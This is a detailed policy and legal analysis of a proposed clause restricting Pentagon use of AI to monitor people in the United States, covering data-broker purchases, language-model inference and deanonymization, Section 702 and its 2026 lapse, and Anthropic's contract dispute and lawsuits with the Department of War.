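The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a bipartisan bill, would require warrants for such purchases and make many other changes to surveillance law. Its supporters wanted to include it in the renewal of Section 702, a foreign-intelligence law that was due to expire in April 2026. Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, argued for including it in the renewal on behalf of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group that also endorsed a rival bill, the Protect Liberty and End Warrantless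 Surveillance Act. Congress passed only short extensions of Section 702 and then let it lapse in June. The Government Surveillance Reform Act was still pending that summer.

The purchase bills would stop an agency from acquiring the data, whatever software it planned to use. Senator Slotkin's surveillance clause would let the Pentagon acquire the data but restrict what it could do with AI afterward. Someone who worries mainly about the government holding a record of everyone's movements will therefore find the clause weak. But the clause also covers AI analysis of public posts, which the purchase bills would do little about because the Pentagon can collect them without paying a broker.

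### What language models add

Analysts could already learn a great deal from purchased data without language models. Software such as Palantir's Gotham was combining location records, financial transactions and social media, mostly by matching names or phone numbers across datasets. Removing names never protected people much, because a phone that is at one house every night and one office every weekday probably belongs to the only person who lives at that house and works at that office. A former Babel Street employee told Cox that "we could absolutely deanonymize a person" from Locate X data.

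Language models can do something similar with writing. Just Security describes studies in which AI agents matched pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles, using the substance and style of what people had written. The agents also identified some participants in a published set of interviews with the identifying details removed. Someone who posts without a name, phone number or email address may still mention a hometown, an unusual job and a sick dog, and a model can look for a person who fits all three.

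Models can also infer facts that people never stated. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave several models comments by 520 Reddit users and asked for details such as each person's age, income, occupation and city. The best model, GPT-4, matched the researchers' labels on its first guess about 85% of the time. Those labels were partly human judgments, so the share of guesses that were true may differ. The study did not test political views, but Just Security cites other studies in which models accurately inferred political ideology from text that did not disclose it.

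These abilities become more powerful when an agency combines them with purchased data. A broker's file might show that a phone was at a march, and another file might link the phone to a social media account. A model can then read all the account's posts and summarize its owner's politics. An analyst could also ask a model which people in a dataset are likely to organize an anti-abortion rally or join a protest against Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and then look up where their phones have been.

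The model's answers will sometimes be wrong, and its output may not show which ones. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated the probability that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%. An analyst may also have reason to accept a doubtful result, because ignoring a real threat could end their career, while following a false lead usually does them little harm.

### Why a very accurate search can be mostly wrong

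Even a model far more reliable than these would make many mistakes if the Pentagon used it to look for rare threats among ordinary people. Suppose a purchased dataset covers 5 million people, 500 of whom are planning violence, and a model correctly flags 99% of those 500 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The numbers are invented and favorable to the model.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
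|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real threats | 495 | 5 | 500 |
| Everyone else | 49,995 | 4,949,505 | 4,999,500 |
| All people | 50,490 | 4,949,510 | 5,000,000 |

The model finds 495 of the 500 threats, but it also flags almost 50,000 harmless people, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags are real threats. Harmless people outnumber threats by about 10,000 to one, so even a 1% false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections. For half of the flagged people to be real threats, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

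A defender of the search would say that it usefully narrows 5 million people to 50,000, and that nobody should be arrested because of a flag alone. A second test with the same accuracy would cut the list to about 490 real threats and 500 harmless people, but only if the two tests make different mistakes. Two models analyzing the same posts will often misinterpret the same joke. If an analyst instead spent half an hour on each person flagged, the work would take about 25,000 hours, and the government would have examined the private lives of nearly 50,000 people who posed no threat.

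The model's flags are far more likely to be right if the search starts with good reasons to suspect particular people. Suppose tips and other evidence point to 1,000 people, of whom 100 are real threats. The same model would correctly flag 99 of the threats and wrongly flag nine other people, so more than nine in ten of its flags would be right. Requiring an individualized basis therefore makes the model's answers much more useful as well as protecting privacy.

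### Two searches of one database

Suppose an Army counterintelligence unit in Michigan has bought a year of phone-location data covering the state. The data has advertising IDs but no names. The unit wants to run two searches.

The first is for every phone that appeared at each of three recent protests outside an Army recruiting station in Detroit. An AI system finds the phones, infers where their owners live, matches them to names and social media accounts, and writes a profile of each person. It profiles the woman who joined the first protest because she also went to the other two.

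The unit is using AI to track and profile people in the United States, but an individualized, articulable legal basis is much harder to identify. The unit knows only that she attended three protests, which the First Amendment protects. If the clause requires suspicion of a particular person, it bans the search. If general legal authority is enough, the unit could cite its duty to protect the recruiting station. If the unit only wants a list of regular protesters, its sole purpose is to watch protected activity, and the second sentence of the clause bans the search on any reading. The Pentagon's current manual for intelligence units already bans this for US persons. The unit has another purpose if someone broke a window at each protest and it is looking for that person.

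The second search concerns a soldier at a nearby base. A colleague reported that he copied classified files, and security cameras recorded him meeting a foreign intelligence officer. The unit has opened a documented counterintelligence inquiry and asks the AI system to trace his phone and look for other meetings.

This search also uses AI to track a person in the United States, but the unit can cite specific facts about him and its authority to investigate them. The clause would permit the search if "legal basis" means either suspicion or authority. It would forbid the search only if the term means a court order, which is the least likely reading. The second sentence does not apply because spying is not protected activity.

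The search could still spread to other people. To find out whom the soldier met, the system has to look at phones that were near his, and many will belong to strangers in the same café. A sensible reading would let the unit check which phones were there but require a separate basis before it profiled their owners, though the clause does not define this limit.

The phrase "regardless of the origin of the data used" matters more for these two searches than for any involving soldiers or drones. The government mainly defends its purchases of data by arguing that buying data is different from compelling someone to hand it over. The phrase makes that difference irrelevant once the Pentagon uses AI to monitor people.

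The unit could still keep the data and buy more, and an analyst could do much of the first search without AI. The analyst could use a map tool like Locate X to draw a shape around each protest, save the three lists of phones and use an ordinary database to find the phones on all three. The analyst could then look up the addresses where those phones are kept overnight. This would take longer than using a model, but might take only a few weeks for a few hundred protesters. The Privacy Act and the Pentagon's own rules might forbid the resulting files, but the surveillance clause would not apply.

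## Americans' messages in foreign-intelligence databases

Data brokers mostly sell metadata. The Pentagon's NSA also holds the contents of Americans' emails and phone calls, which it picks up while spying on foreigners. The government doesn't call this domestic surveillance, because the foreigners are the targets. Senator Slotkin's surveillance clause is especially hard to apply here, since Congress has written detailed rules for much of this data and the clause doesn't mention them.

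### Three ways the messages arrive

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) created a court of eleven federal judges who hear the government's applications in secret. To wiretap someone inside the country for foreign intelligence, the government must usually show probable cause that the person is a foreign power or its agent, such as a spy, and that a foreign power or agent uses the targeted phone or account. In January 2025, a judge rejected an FBI application that failed the second part of this test, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) counts 278 orders based on probable cause in 2025, covering about 606 targets, of whom 49 were US persons.

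Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, works on a much larger scale. Its targets must be foreigners whom the government reasonably believes to be outside the United States. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit yearly "certifications", each describing a category of intelligence: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, drug trafficking. The court reviews the certifications and the agencies' rules for choosing targets, handling data and searching it, but it doesn't approve individual targets. The NSA picks the targets, records its reasons for each, and has American communications companies hand over the messages.

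The NSA only has to expect that a target has, or will send or receive, foreign intelligence; the target does not have to be dangerous. If the Detroit woman's cousin overseas were a clerk in a foreign ministry, the NSA could target the cousin's email account and would then receive everything the woman had written to it, including her account of the march. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* notes that the NSA has steadfastly refused to quantify how many Americans' communications it acquires this way.

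The third source is surveillance abroad under Executive Order 12333, which also limits what intelligence agencies may collect at home. It lets agencies collect in bulk, without choosing a target first. Under a program called SOMALGET, the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. Those recordings would have included an American tourist's calls home from a local mobile phone. No court supervises this collection, and the government publishes no yearly figures on it. Just Security considers it almost certain that this collection is far larger than collection under Section 702. That is plausible, but much of the public evidence comes from documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013.

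The figures for Section 702 are much better:

| Section 702 activity | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Foreign targets (estimate) | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| US-person search terms for message contents: NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| NSA searches of metadata alone for US persons (estimate) | 8,358 | 6,444 | 8,328 |
| US-person search terms: FBI | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |

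The FBI's reporting years run from December to November. One American can account for several terms, such as a name, a phone number and two email addresses, so there are fewer people than terms. The NSA counts each term used to search contents once, no matter how often its analysts use it. The number of targets rose by about 20% in 2025, and each new target adds messages from any Americans who write to that person.

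### The lapse of Section 702

Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date, and in 2026 it failed to renew the law in time. A procedural vote failed in the Senate on 5 June, when seven Republicans joined Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). Six days later the House failed to pass a short-term extension and left for a recess, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported. The dispute over warrants was years old, but it had worsened when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to lead ODNI temporarily, and Democratic support for the law collapsed, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

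Section 702 therefore expired on 12 June, but the surveillance did not stop. The court had approved a year of certifications in March, and the law lets collection continue until they expire on 17 March 2027. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group that wants stricter limits, accused the program's supporters of "fearmongering" for warning that the program would "go dark". Companies must still hand over messages while the certifications last. Some lawmakers feared that a company might refuse and go to court, but *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that advocates on all sides expected such a challenge to fail.

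The lapse also removed the requirement that the government get an individual court order before targeting an American abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the expiry date applied to all of FISA's Title VII, which included that requirement. Executive Order 12333 still requires the attorney general to find probable cause in such cases, but the attorney general works for the president. The first sentence of Slotkin's clause would not protect these Americans either, because it covers only people in the United States.

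In November the attorney general, the director of national intelligence and the CIA director asked Congress to renew Section 702, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), but it had not done so by early December. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wants to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, to which Slotkin has also tried to add her clause. Some supporters of the program want to act before Democrats, who won both chambers in the midterm elections, take control. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) quotes Representative Jim Himes of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, as predicting "a very different 702" if the decision waited until 2027.

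Senator Ron Wyden, who has long sought a warrant requirement, opposes renewing the program without major reforms. Twenty-seven groups also oppose such a renewal, and their letter, described in Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), asked leaders to keep the program out of the defense bill. House and Senate negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November.

### What a language model does to the privacy rules

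The agencies' "minimization" rules are supposed to limit how long they keep Americans' messages after collection, how analysts search them and whom the agencies name in reports. Just Security argues that language models weaken all these limits without formally breaking any of them. The argument is strong, though stronger for some rules than others.

Agencies must generally delete Americans' messages after five years unless someone has found a reason to keep them. The Pentagon manual's 25-year limit covers incidentally collected information more broadly. An agency can keep a message longer if a senior official certifies in writing that foreign-intelligence work requires it. This exception used to be hard to use at scale because someone had to read each message and write the reason. A model could draft a hundred thousand reasons in a day, leaving the official to sign a list. Analysts may also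 mark more messages as potentially useful in case a model later finds a connection they missed.

But a model could equally search for messages containing family gossip and medical news and recommend deleting them before the five years are up. The rule doesn't favor either use, but an agency probably has more reason to keep a message than to delete it, since nobody gets blamed for keeping one that turns out to be useless.

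The NSA usually masks Americans' names in reports it sends to other agencies, replacing each with a phrase such as "a U.S. person". An official who wants the name must explain why, and the NSA records the request. In 2025 the NSA revealed 24,487 identities in response to such requests, almost twice as many as in 2024. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign hackers trying to break into critical infrastructure, so the total is a poor measure of routine practice.

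A model may be able to work out a masked US person's name without an unmasking request. Suppose one report mentions a US person in Detroit with a cousin in a certain ministry, and another mentions a US person who teaches chemistry and attended a protest in May. A model with both reports and internet access might link them and identify her in seconds, and the NSA would have no record that anyone had unmasked her. A clever analyst could always have done the same, but only for a few people at a time. The model may also identify the wrong person.

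The rules on searches are the most important here, because a search is how an American who was never a target comes to an analyst's attention. NSA lawyers must approve the search term before the agency's analysts search the contents of Section 702 messages for an American. FISA also required agencies to record every US-person term they used. The Justice Department later reviews all of the NSA's approvals, and ODNI reviews a sample.

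These checks are designed for searches in which an analyst types a person's name, number or address. A model can also search by meaning. If an analyst asks who is organizing a protest, the model could return the Detroit woman's email even if she never used the word "protest" and the analyst had never heard of her. The search would contain no US-person term for a lawyer to approve or an auditor to find. Just Security concludes that a model can in effect avoid the limits on reaching one American's information "by accessing all Americans’ information".

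Such a search would not necessarily be lawful. According to ODNI, every search of Section 702 data, whether or not it concerns an American, must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence. The analyst needs specific facts to support that expectation and must tailor the search to avoid retrieving other material. A question about protest organizers fails this test if no such facts support it. Using the model mainly bypasses the approval and the audit trail, which makes an improper search much harder to catch. Agencies could partly fix this by logging every question and every American who appears in the answers.

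Intelligence directives require analysts to identify the sources behind their reports, describe how credible those sources are and separate facts from inferences. A model that answers from its training data can't reliably do this. One that retrieves and cites specific intercepted messages does better, because an analyst can check its claims against them. But a prediction that someone will become dangerous is hard to check. If the person never attacks anybody, the model may have been wrong, or something may have changed the person's mind.

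In July, Just Security reported that Congress had not addressed the use of AI in Section 702 programs, and that any analysis by the surveillance court was still classified. It called on Congress to require agencies to disclose how their models perform and show that the privacy rules still work when analysts use the models. Scott cites a New Yorker story suggesting that Anthropic was willing to let its models analyze Section 702 data containing Americans' messages, despite its objections to domestic mass surveillance.

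### The agencies' case

Michigan Public (2026) reports that, by the government's count, Section 702 contributes to over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. The Senate Republican Leader's page *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quotes a Joint Chiefs of Staff statement that losing it "would increase risk to the Joint Force". The page also credits the program, including searches for US persons, with helping diplomats who were negotiating the release of American hostages.

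Agencies sometimes search for Americans to protect them or to clear them of suspicion. The NSA may look for a company's email addresses because foreign hackers have attacked it. The FBI classed 786 of its 7,413 search terms in 2025 as primarily for protecting the person concerned. ODNI gives the example of a quick search that rules out a traveler who shares a name and some biographical details with a terrorist. An AI model that reads more of the context might clear such people faster and spare them having an analyst read their messages.

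The Justice Department reviews each of the NSA's targeting decisions, and the government reports every violation it identifies to the court and to Congress. In February 2025 the court rejected the first certification for drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not clearly include FISA's stricter standard for information about Americans. It approved a corrected version in April. The FBI's searches for Americans fell 94% between 2022 and 2025, according to the agencies' fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*.

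That decline supports the view that rules and audits can change an agency's behavior. But it followed what the surveillance court called "persistent and widespread" violations by the FBI, which had searched for people arrested during protests and for political donors. Existing oversight eventually found these searches, after the FBI had made a great many of them, partly because the FBI had typed in names. A search by meaning might have left no name to find.

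Some of the outside checks have also weakened. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs and has access to classified records. In 2023 a majority of its members recommended that the surveillance court approve searches for Americans. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving one member in office. The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum, without which it generally can't open new investigations. Two of the removed members sued and won before a trial judge, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. ODNI cites a September 2025 board report, published without a quorum, that found agencies had updated their privacy policies as a presidential order required.

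The public also knows less about the surveillance court's recent work than Congress seems to have intended. A 2024 statute gives the government 180 days to review the court's significant opinions for release. In October, *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) accused the administration of misusing Section 702 and then illegally concealing a ruling that criticized it.

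### Three searches by one analyst

Suppose an NSA analyst uses a language model for three tasks, and the Detroit woman appears in each. In all three, the analyst is using AI and the woman is in the United States. The remaining questions are whether the NSA has an individualized, articulable legal basis for examining her and whether protected activity is the sole purpose of examining her.

In the first job, the surveillance court has found probable cause that she works for a foreign intelligence service and has issued an order naming her. The analyst asks the model to summarize her intercepted messages. The order is individualized and rests on stated facts, so it satisfies the clause whether "legal basis" means suspicion, a court order or general authority. Her protest activity isn't the purpose, so the second sentence doesn't matter.

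The second job is a search for her email address, which the NSA has found on a foreign hacker's list of victims. An NSA lawyer approves the search because her address being on the list makes the search likely to reveal what the hacker took. The agency has specific facts about her but doesn't suspect her of anything. A very strict version of the suspicion reading would bar the NSA from using AI for this search, which would make little sense for a law meant to protect her. Courts could avoid that result by requiring specific facts that connect a person to a lawful mission, as either a suspect or a victim.

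In the third job, the analyst names no one and asks whether a foreign government is paying for protests at American bases. The model searches all the Section 702 messages, lists everyone in the United States who seems to be organizing such a protest, and profiles each of them. The woman is on the list because of what she wrote to her cousin.

The existing rules might well allow this search because foreign funding is a legitimate intelligence subject, although lawyers could argue over whether the search was narrow enough. The clause would forbid it under the suspicion reading. The yearly certification covers intelligence about foreign governments in general and names nobody. The NSA's written reasons for targeting the cousin explain why it reads the cousin's mail, but they give no reason to profile her.

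On the authority reading, the government would argue that a court had approved the certification and the search rules, and that her messages to a lawful target connected her to both. This argument is stronger than one based on a base commander's general duty to protect the gate, because judges have reviewed the program. But it still leaves "individualized" with very little meaning, since the same certification would cover every American in the database. The second sentence of the clause wouldn't settle the matter, because looking for foreign money is another purpose.

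A narrower search might be legal even under the strict reading. If the analyst already had evidence that one foreign official was paying protesters, the model could read that official's messages to find out who was paid. The NSA would be monitoring the official, and once the model found a payment to someone in Detroit, the agency would have facts about that person too. Under this approach, the NSA could follow foreign targets to their American contacts but could not use AI to sort through all the Americans in its files. The clause doesn't draw this line expressly, but the word "individualized" fits it fairly well.

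### When two statutes overlap

The government could also argue that the clause doesn't apply to Section 702 data at all. FISA is a long, specialized law with its own rules for searches. Slotkin's clause is two sentences about AI, and it neither mentions FISA nor contains the usual phrase for overriding other laws, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The government could argue that Congress would have been explicit if it had wanted to change how the NSA searches its most valuable database.

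Courts first try to give effect to both statutes. They are reluctant to find that a new law has repealed part of an old one without saying so, which lawyers call implied repeal. Congress can repeal a law explicitly, and a judge who infers a repeal may be undoing something that legislators never voted to undo. The leading example is *Morton v. Mancari* (1974). A 1934 law gave Native Americans preference for jobs at the Bureau of Indian Affairs, and a 1972 law banned racial discrimination in federal employment. Other employees argued that the newer law had ended the preference. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a general statute ordinarily doesn't displace a specific one unless the two are irreconcilable or Congress clearly intended it.

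Government lawyers would cite *Mancari* and argue that Section 702 is the specific law and the clause is the general one. But one could just as easily call the clause the specific law, because it is the one about AI. More importantly, the two laws don't conflict in the way the government would need. Section 702 allows the NSA to collect and search messages but doesn't require it to search them with a language model. The NSA could obey both laws by using AI where it had an individualized basis and ordinary search tools otherwise.

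The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola* (2014). Coca-Cola sold a "pomegranate blueberry" drink that was 0.3% pomegranate juice, and it argued that federal food-labeling rules allowed the name. The Court let a competitor sue under a separate law against misleading descriptions, because a company could comply with both. By the same logic, an agency allowed to search under FISA would still have to obey a limit on AI.

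So the clause probably would apply to Section 702 data. The government's better argument is that its procedures satisfy the clause, because a program that Congress authorized and a court approved is a "legal basis". A judge who wanted to avoid disrupting the program could accept this argument to reconcile the two laws. The outcome would again depend on how strictly the judge read "individualized".

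The timing of Section 702's renewal could matter a little. If Congress put both the clause and Section 702 in the same defense act, a court would presume it meant both to apply, and neither side could claim the later law replaced the earlier one. If Congress instead passed the clause now and renewed Section 702 in March, the government could say Congress had approved the NSA's known practices after restricting AI. That argument would be weak unless the members voting knew the NSA used AI in this way.

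Data collected abroad under Executive Order 12333 is legally simpler. A statute outranks an executive order, so the NSA couldn't rely on the order to avoid a limit set by Congress. The president might claim a constitutional power over foreign intelligence that Congress can't restrict, but courts are most skeptical of such claims when a statute forbids the action. No court approves targets or procedures for this data, and bulk collection by definition begins without a reason to choose any particular person. If "legal basis" requires facts about a person, the clause would therefore add more protection here than for any other NSA data. If general authority is enough, the government would cite the executive order itself.

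The surveillance court reviews the Section 702 procedures for compliance with FISA and the Fourth Amendment, and it might conclude that enforcing the clause's separate limit on AI was outside its authority. It has no role in overseas collection under the executive order. Where the court did not review the clause, the NSA's lawyers and the Justice Department would decide in secret what it meant.

Congress could avoid much of this by stating that the clause applies to information collected under FISA and Executive Order 12333, and by requiring a log of AI searches that return Americans' messages. Besides the defense bill, it could use the annual intelligence authorization act, which sets policy for the spy agencies. The act for fiscal 2015 set the five-year limit on keeping Americans' messages collected without a court order, including those the NSA collects under the executive order. A similar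 provision for fiscal 2027 could set rules for language models and cover the CIA, which holds Section 702 messages but is outside Slotkin's clause.

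## The Anthropic contract and the demand for any lawful use

The Pentagon gets its most capable language models from private companies, whose contracts can forbid uses the law allows, as Anthropic's did from the start. The fullest account of how the arrangement broke down is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts of one of Anthropic's two lawsuits.

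### Two limits on paper

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other contractors' platforms. Its terms were looser than the commercial ones. By January 2026 they allowed the Pentagon to use it to analyze foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and do some intelligence collection. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

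Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. It couldn't see what Pentagon staff asked Claude, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon had already installed. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

The Pentagon seemed content with these terms. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

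### The January instruction

The dispute began that fall, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving AI to its three million military and civilian personnel. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier. His AI strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services. Hegseth wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

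The memo also made it easier to combine the Department's data. It let the Pentagon's chief AI office order the release of any Department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and anyone who denied the office's requests had to justify the denial within seven days. Hegseth was removing suppliers' limits on AI while giving AI projects access to more data.

### The February ultimatum

Between December and March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it didn't want Anthropic's terms.

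Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and no vendor would hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

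Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security.

### The disagreement over bulk data

The New York Times reported a more specific disagreement than the court record describes. According to Bang and Gallagher's summary of its reporting, Anthropic agreed to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under FISA but balked at the collection and analysis of unclassified commercial bulk data on Americans. The examples Scott quotes from the Times are "geolocation and web browsing data."

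This account comes from one newspaper, but it fits Amodei's statement, which cites the government's purchases of such records as its example of surveillance that is still legal. Senator Ron Wyden soon asked Anthropic and three rivals whether they prohibited government customers from analyzing this kind of data. He said the disputed practices "may be technically legal".

Anthropic accepted the use of AI on FISA material but not on data bought in bulk, even though FISA material includes private messages that Americans sent to foreigners, which can be more intimate than a phone's location. One reason may be that FISA surveillance is for foreign intelligence, and Amodei's statement supported AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions". FISA surveillance also has a court and detailed rules, which bulk purchases lack. On the suspicion reading, Senator Slotkin's clause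 would be stricter than Anthropic's contract, which apparently had no term against using AI to sort through all the Americans' messages in the NSA's FISA databases.

### The supply-chain designation

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then issued a broader order barring companies that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense.

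The formal justification came afterward, in a four-page memo dated 2 March. Michael wrote that the risk had increased when Anthropic insisted on terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". He also complained about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and about an Anthropic executive having questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

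Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it the next day. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts with opposite answers

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and challenges to them go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

The California case concerned a law that lets the secretary exclude a supplier because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused the law. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other company's model. Lin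 also noted that the Pentagon was still free to choose another supplier. The government had appealed her March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the other case was decided.

The other case, about the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering with the military's AI supply during an active conflict. On 25 September they ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

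CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association, explains that the case depended on what counts as a supply-chain risk. The 2018 law lists sabotage and other ways to "manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that Congress had meant hostile acts, but the majority held that no bad motive was necessary because the issue was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought that Congress was worried about deception and subversion, and that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon disliked would become a security risk.

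The courts also disagreed about whether the designation punished speech. Lin saw it as punishment for public criticism, while the Washington majority treated it as a response to Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms, as in the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, although it lost under the older one. But the government has not been entirely consistent. Lin cited news reports that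 the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April.

### Who should set the limits

The evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its own product was thin, but the Pentagon had a better argument about control, because commanders need to know in advance what they can do with a tool. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Still, "mass surveillance" is vague, and Amodei's statement gives an example without defining it. After a bombing at a base, the Pentagon and Anthropic might disagree in good faith about whether checking every phone that had been nearby was mass surveillance.

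In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security told Axios that it was "completely reasonable" for the Pentagon to want full control within the law, though he blamed the lack of clear rules for the distrust between the two sides.

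A democratic argument also supports the demand for any lawful use. Voters can replace a president and, through the president, a defense secretary, but they have no say in who runs Anthropic. A company that can forbid the use of its AI for surveillance Congress permits could also forbid its use in a military operation most Americans support.

But calling Anthropic's position a veto is a stretch. The company had offered to leave, and Hegseth said he had many other vendors. Refusing to sell a product for one purpose doesn't stop the government from buying another company's product for that purpose. The Pentagon could have ended the contract without designating Anthropic a security risk, and Amodei had acknowledged its right to choose contractors.

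A company can be entitled to refuse such work and still be a poor guardian of everyone else's rights. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that it was not good for a democracy to have either the Pentagon or a company making these decisions.

### Is mass surveillance "already illegal"?

Whether the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, was right to call mass surveillance of Americans illegal depends on what the term means:

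| What "mass surveillance" might mean | Is it already illegal? |
|---|---|
| Intercepting Americans' domestic calls and emails in bulk | Yes, under FISA and the Fourth Amendment |
| Keeping files on citizens only because of their political views | Yes, under the Privacy Act and Pentagon rules |
| Profiling marchers from their public posts to protect a base | Sometimes, but largely under rules the Pentagon can rewrite |
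| Searching foreign-intelligence databases for Americans | No, if the agency follows the search rules |
| Buying Americans' phone locations and browsing records in bulk and analyzing them with AI | No statute generally forbids it, and the constitutional question is open |

Parnell's claim is true of the surveillance most people probably think of first, such as secretly listening to everyone's calls or keeping lists of dissidents. It is false, or at least unproven, for bulk purchases of data, which were reportedly the subject of the dispute. Scott points out that Congress banned bulk collection under FISA in 2015, but agencies can still buy bulk data from brokers.

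The Supreme Court's June decision in *Chatrie* makes the Pentagon's claim somewhat stronger than it was in February, because courts may now treat the purchase of detailed location histories as a search. But the Pentagon can hardly rely on that argument while its own agencies buy the data without warrants. Much of what Amodei calls mass surveillance is legal if the DIA was right to tell Congress that it needed no warrant; otherwise, the Pentagon has been breaking the law.

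Parnell could reply that buying data isn't surveillance until someone uses it to watch people. That distinction is defensible, but it doesn't help much with the reported request to analyze the data with Claude. He could also say that the Pentagon refused the limit on principle and never planned to cross it. This may well be true, and nothing in Lin's account shows that the Pentagon used Claude for mass surveillance. But if the Department had no interest in mass surveillance, a statutory ban would hardly restrict what it does, and it would not give any company a say in military decisions.

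Anthropic's claim that the law hasn't caught up with AI is mostly right about purchased data and public posts. It is less persuasive as a description of the law overall, because the Privacy Act and the Pentagon's own rules already restrict many of the profiles that AI could produce.

### What a statute would change

An "any lawful use" term ordinarily refers to the law in force when the Pentagon uses the product. If Congress passed Slotkin's clause, it would therefore narrow the uses allowed under every such contract on the day it took effect, without renegotiation, unless the contract tied "lawful" to the law on a particular date.

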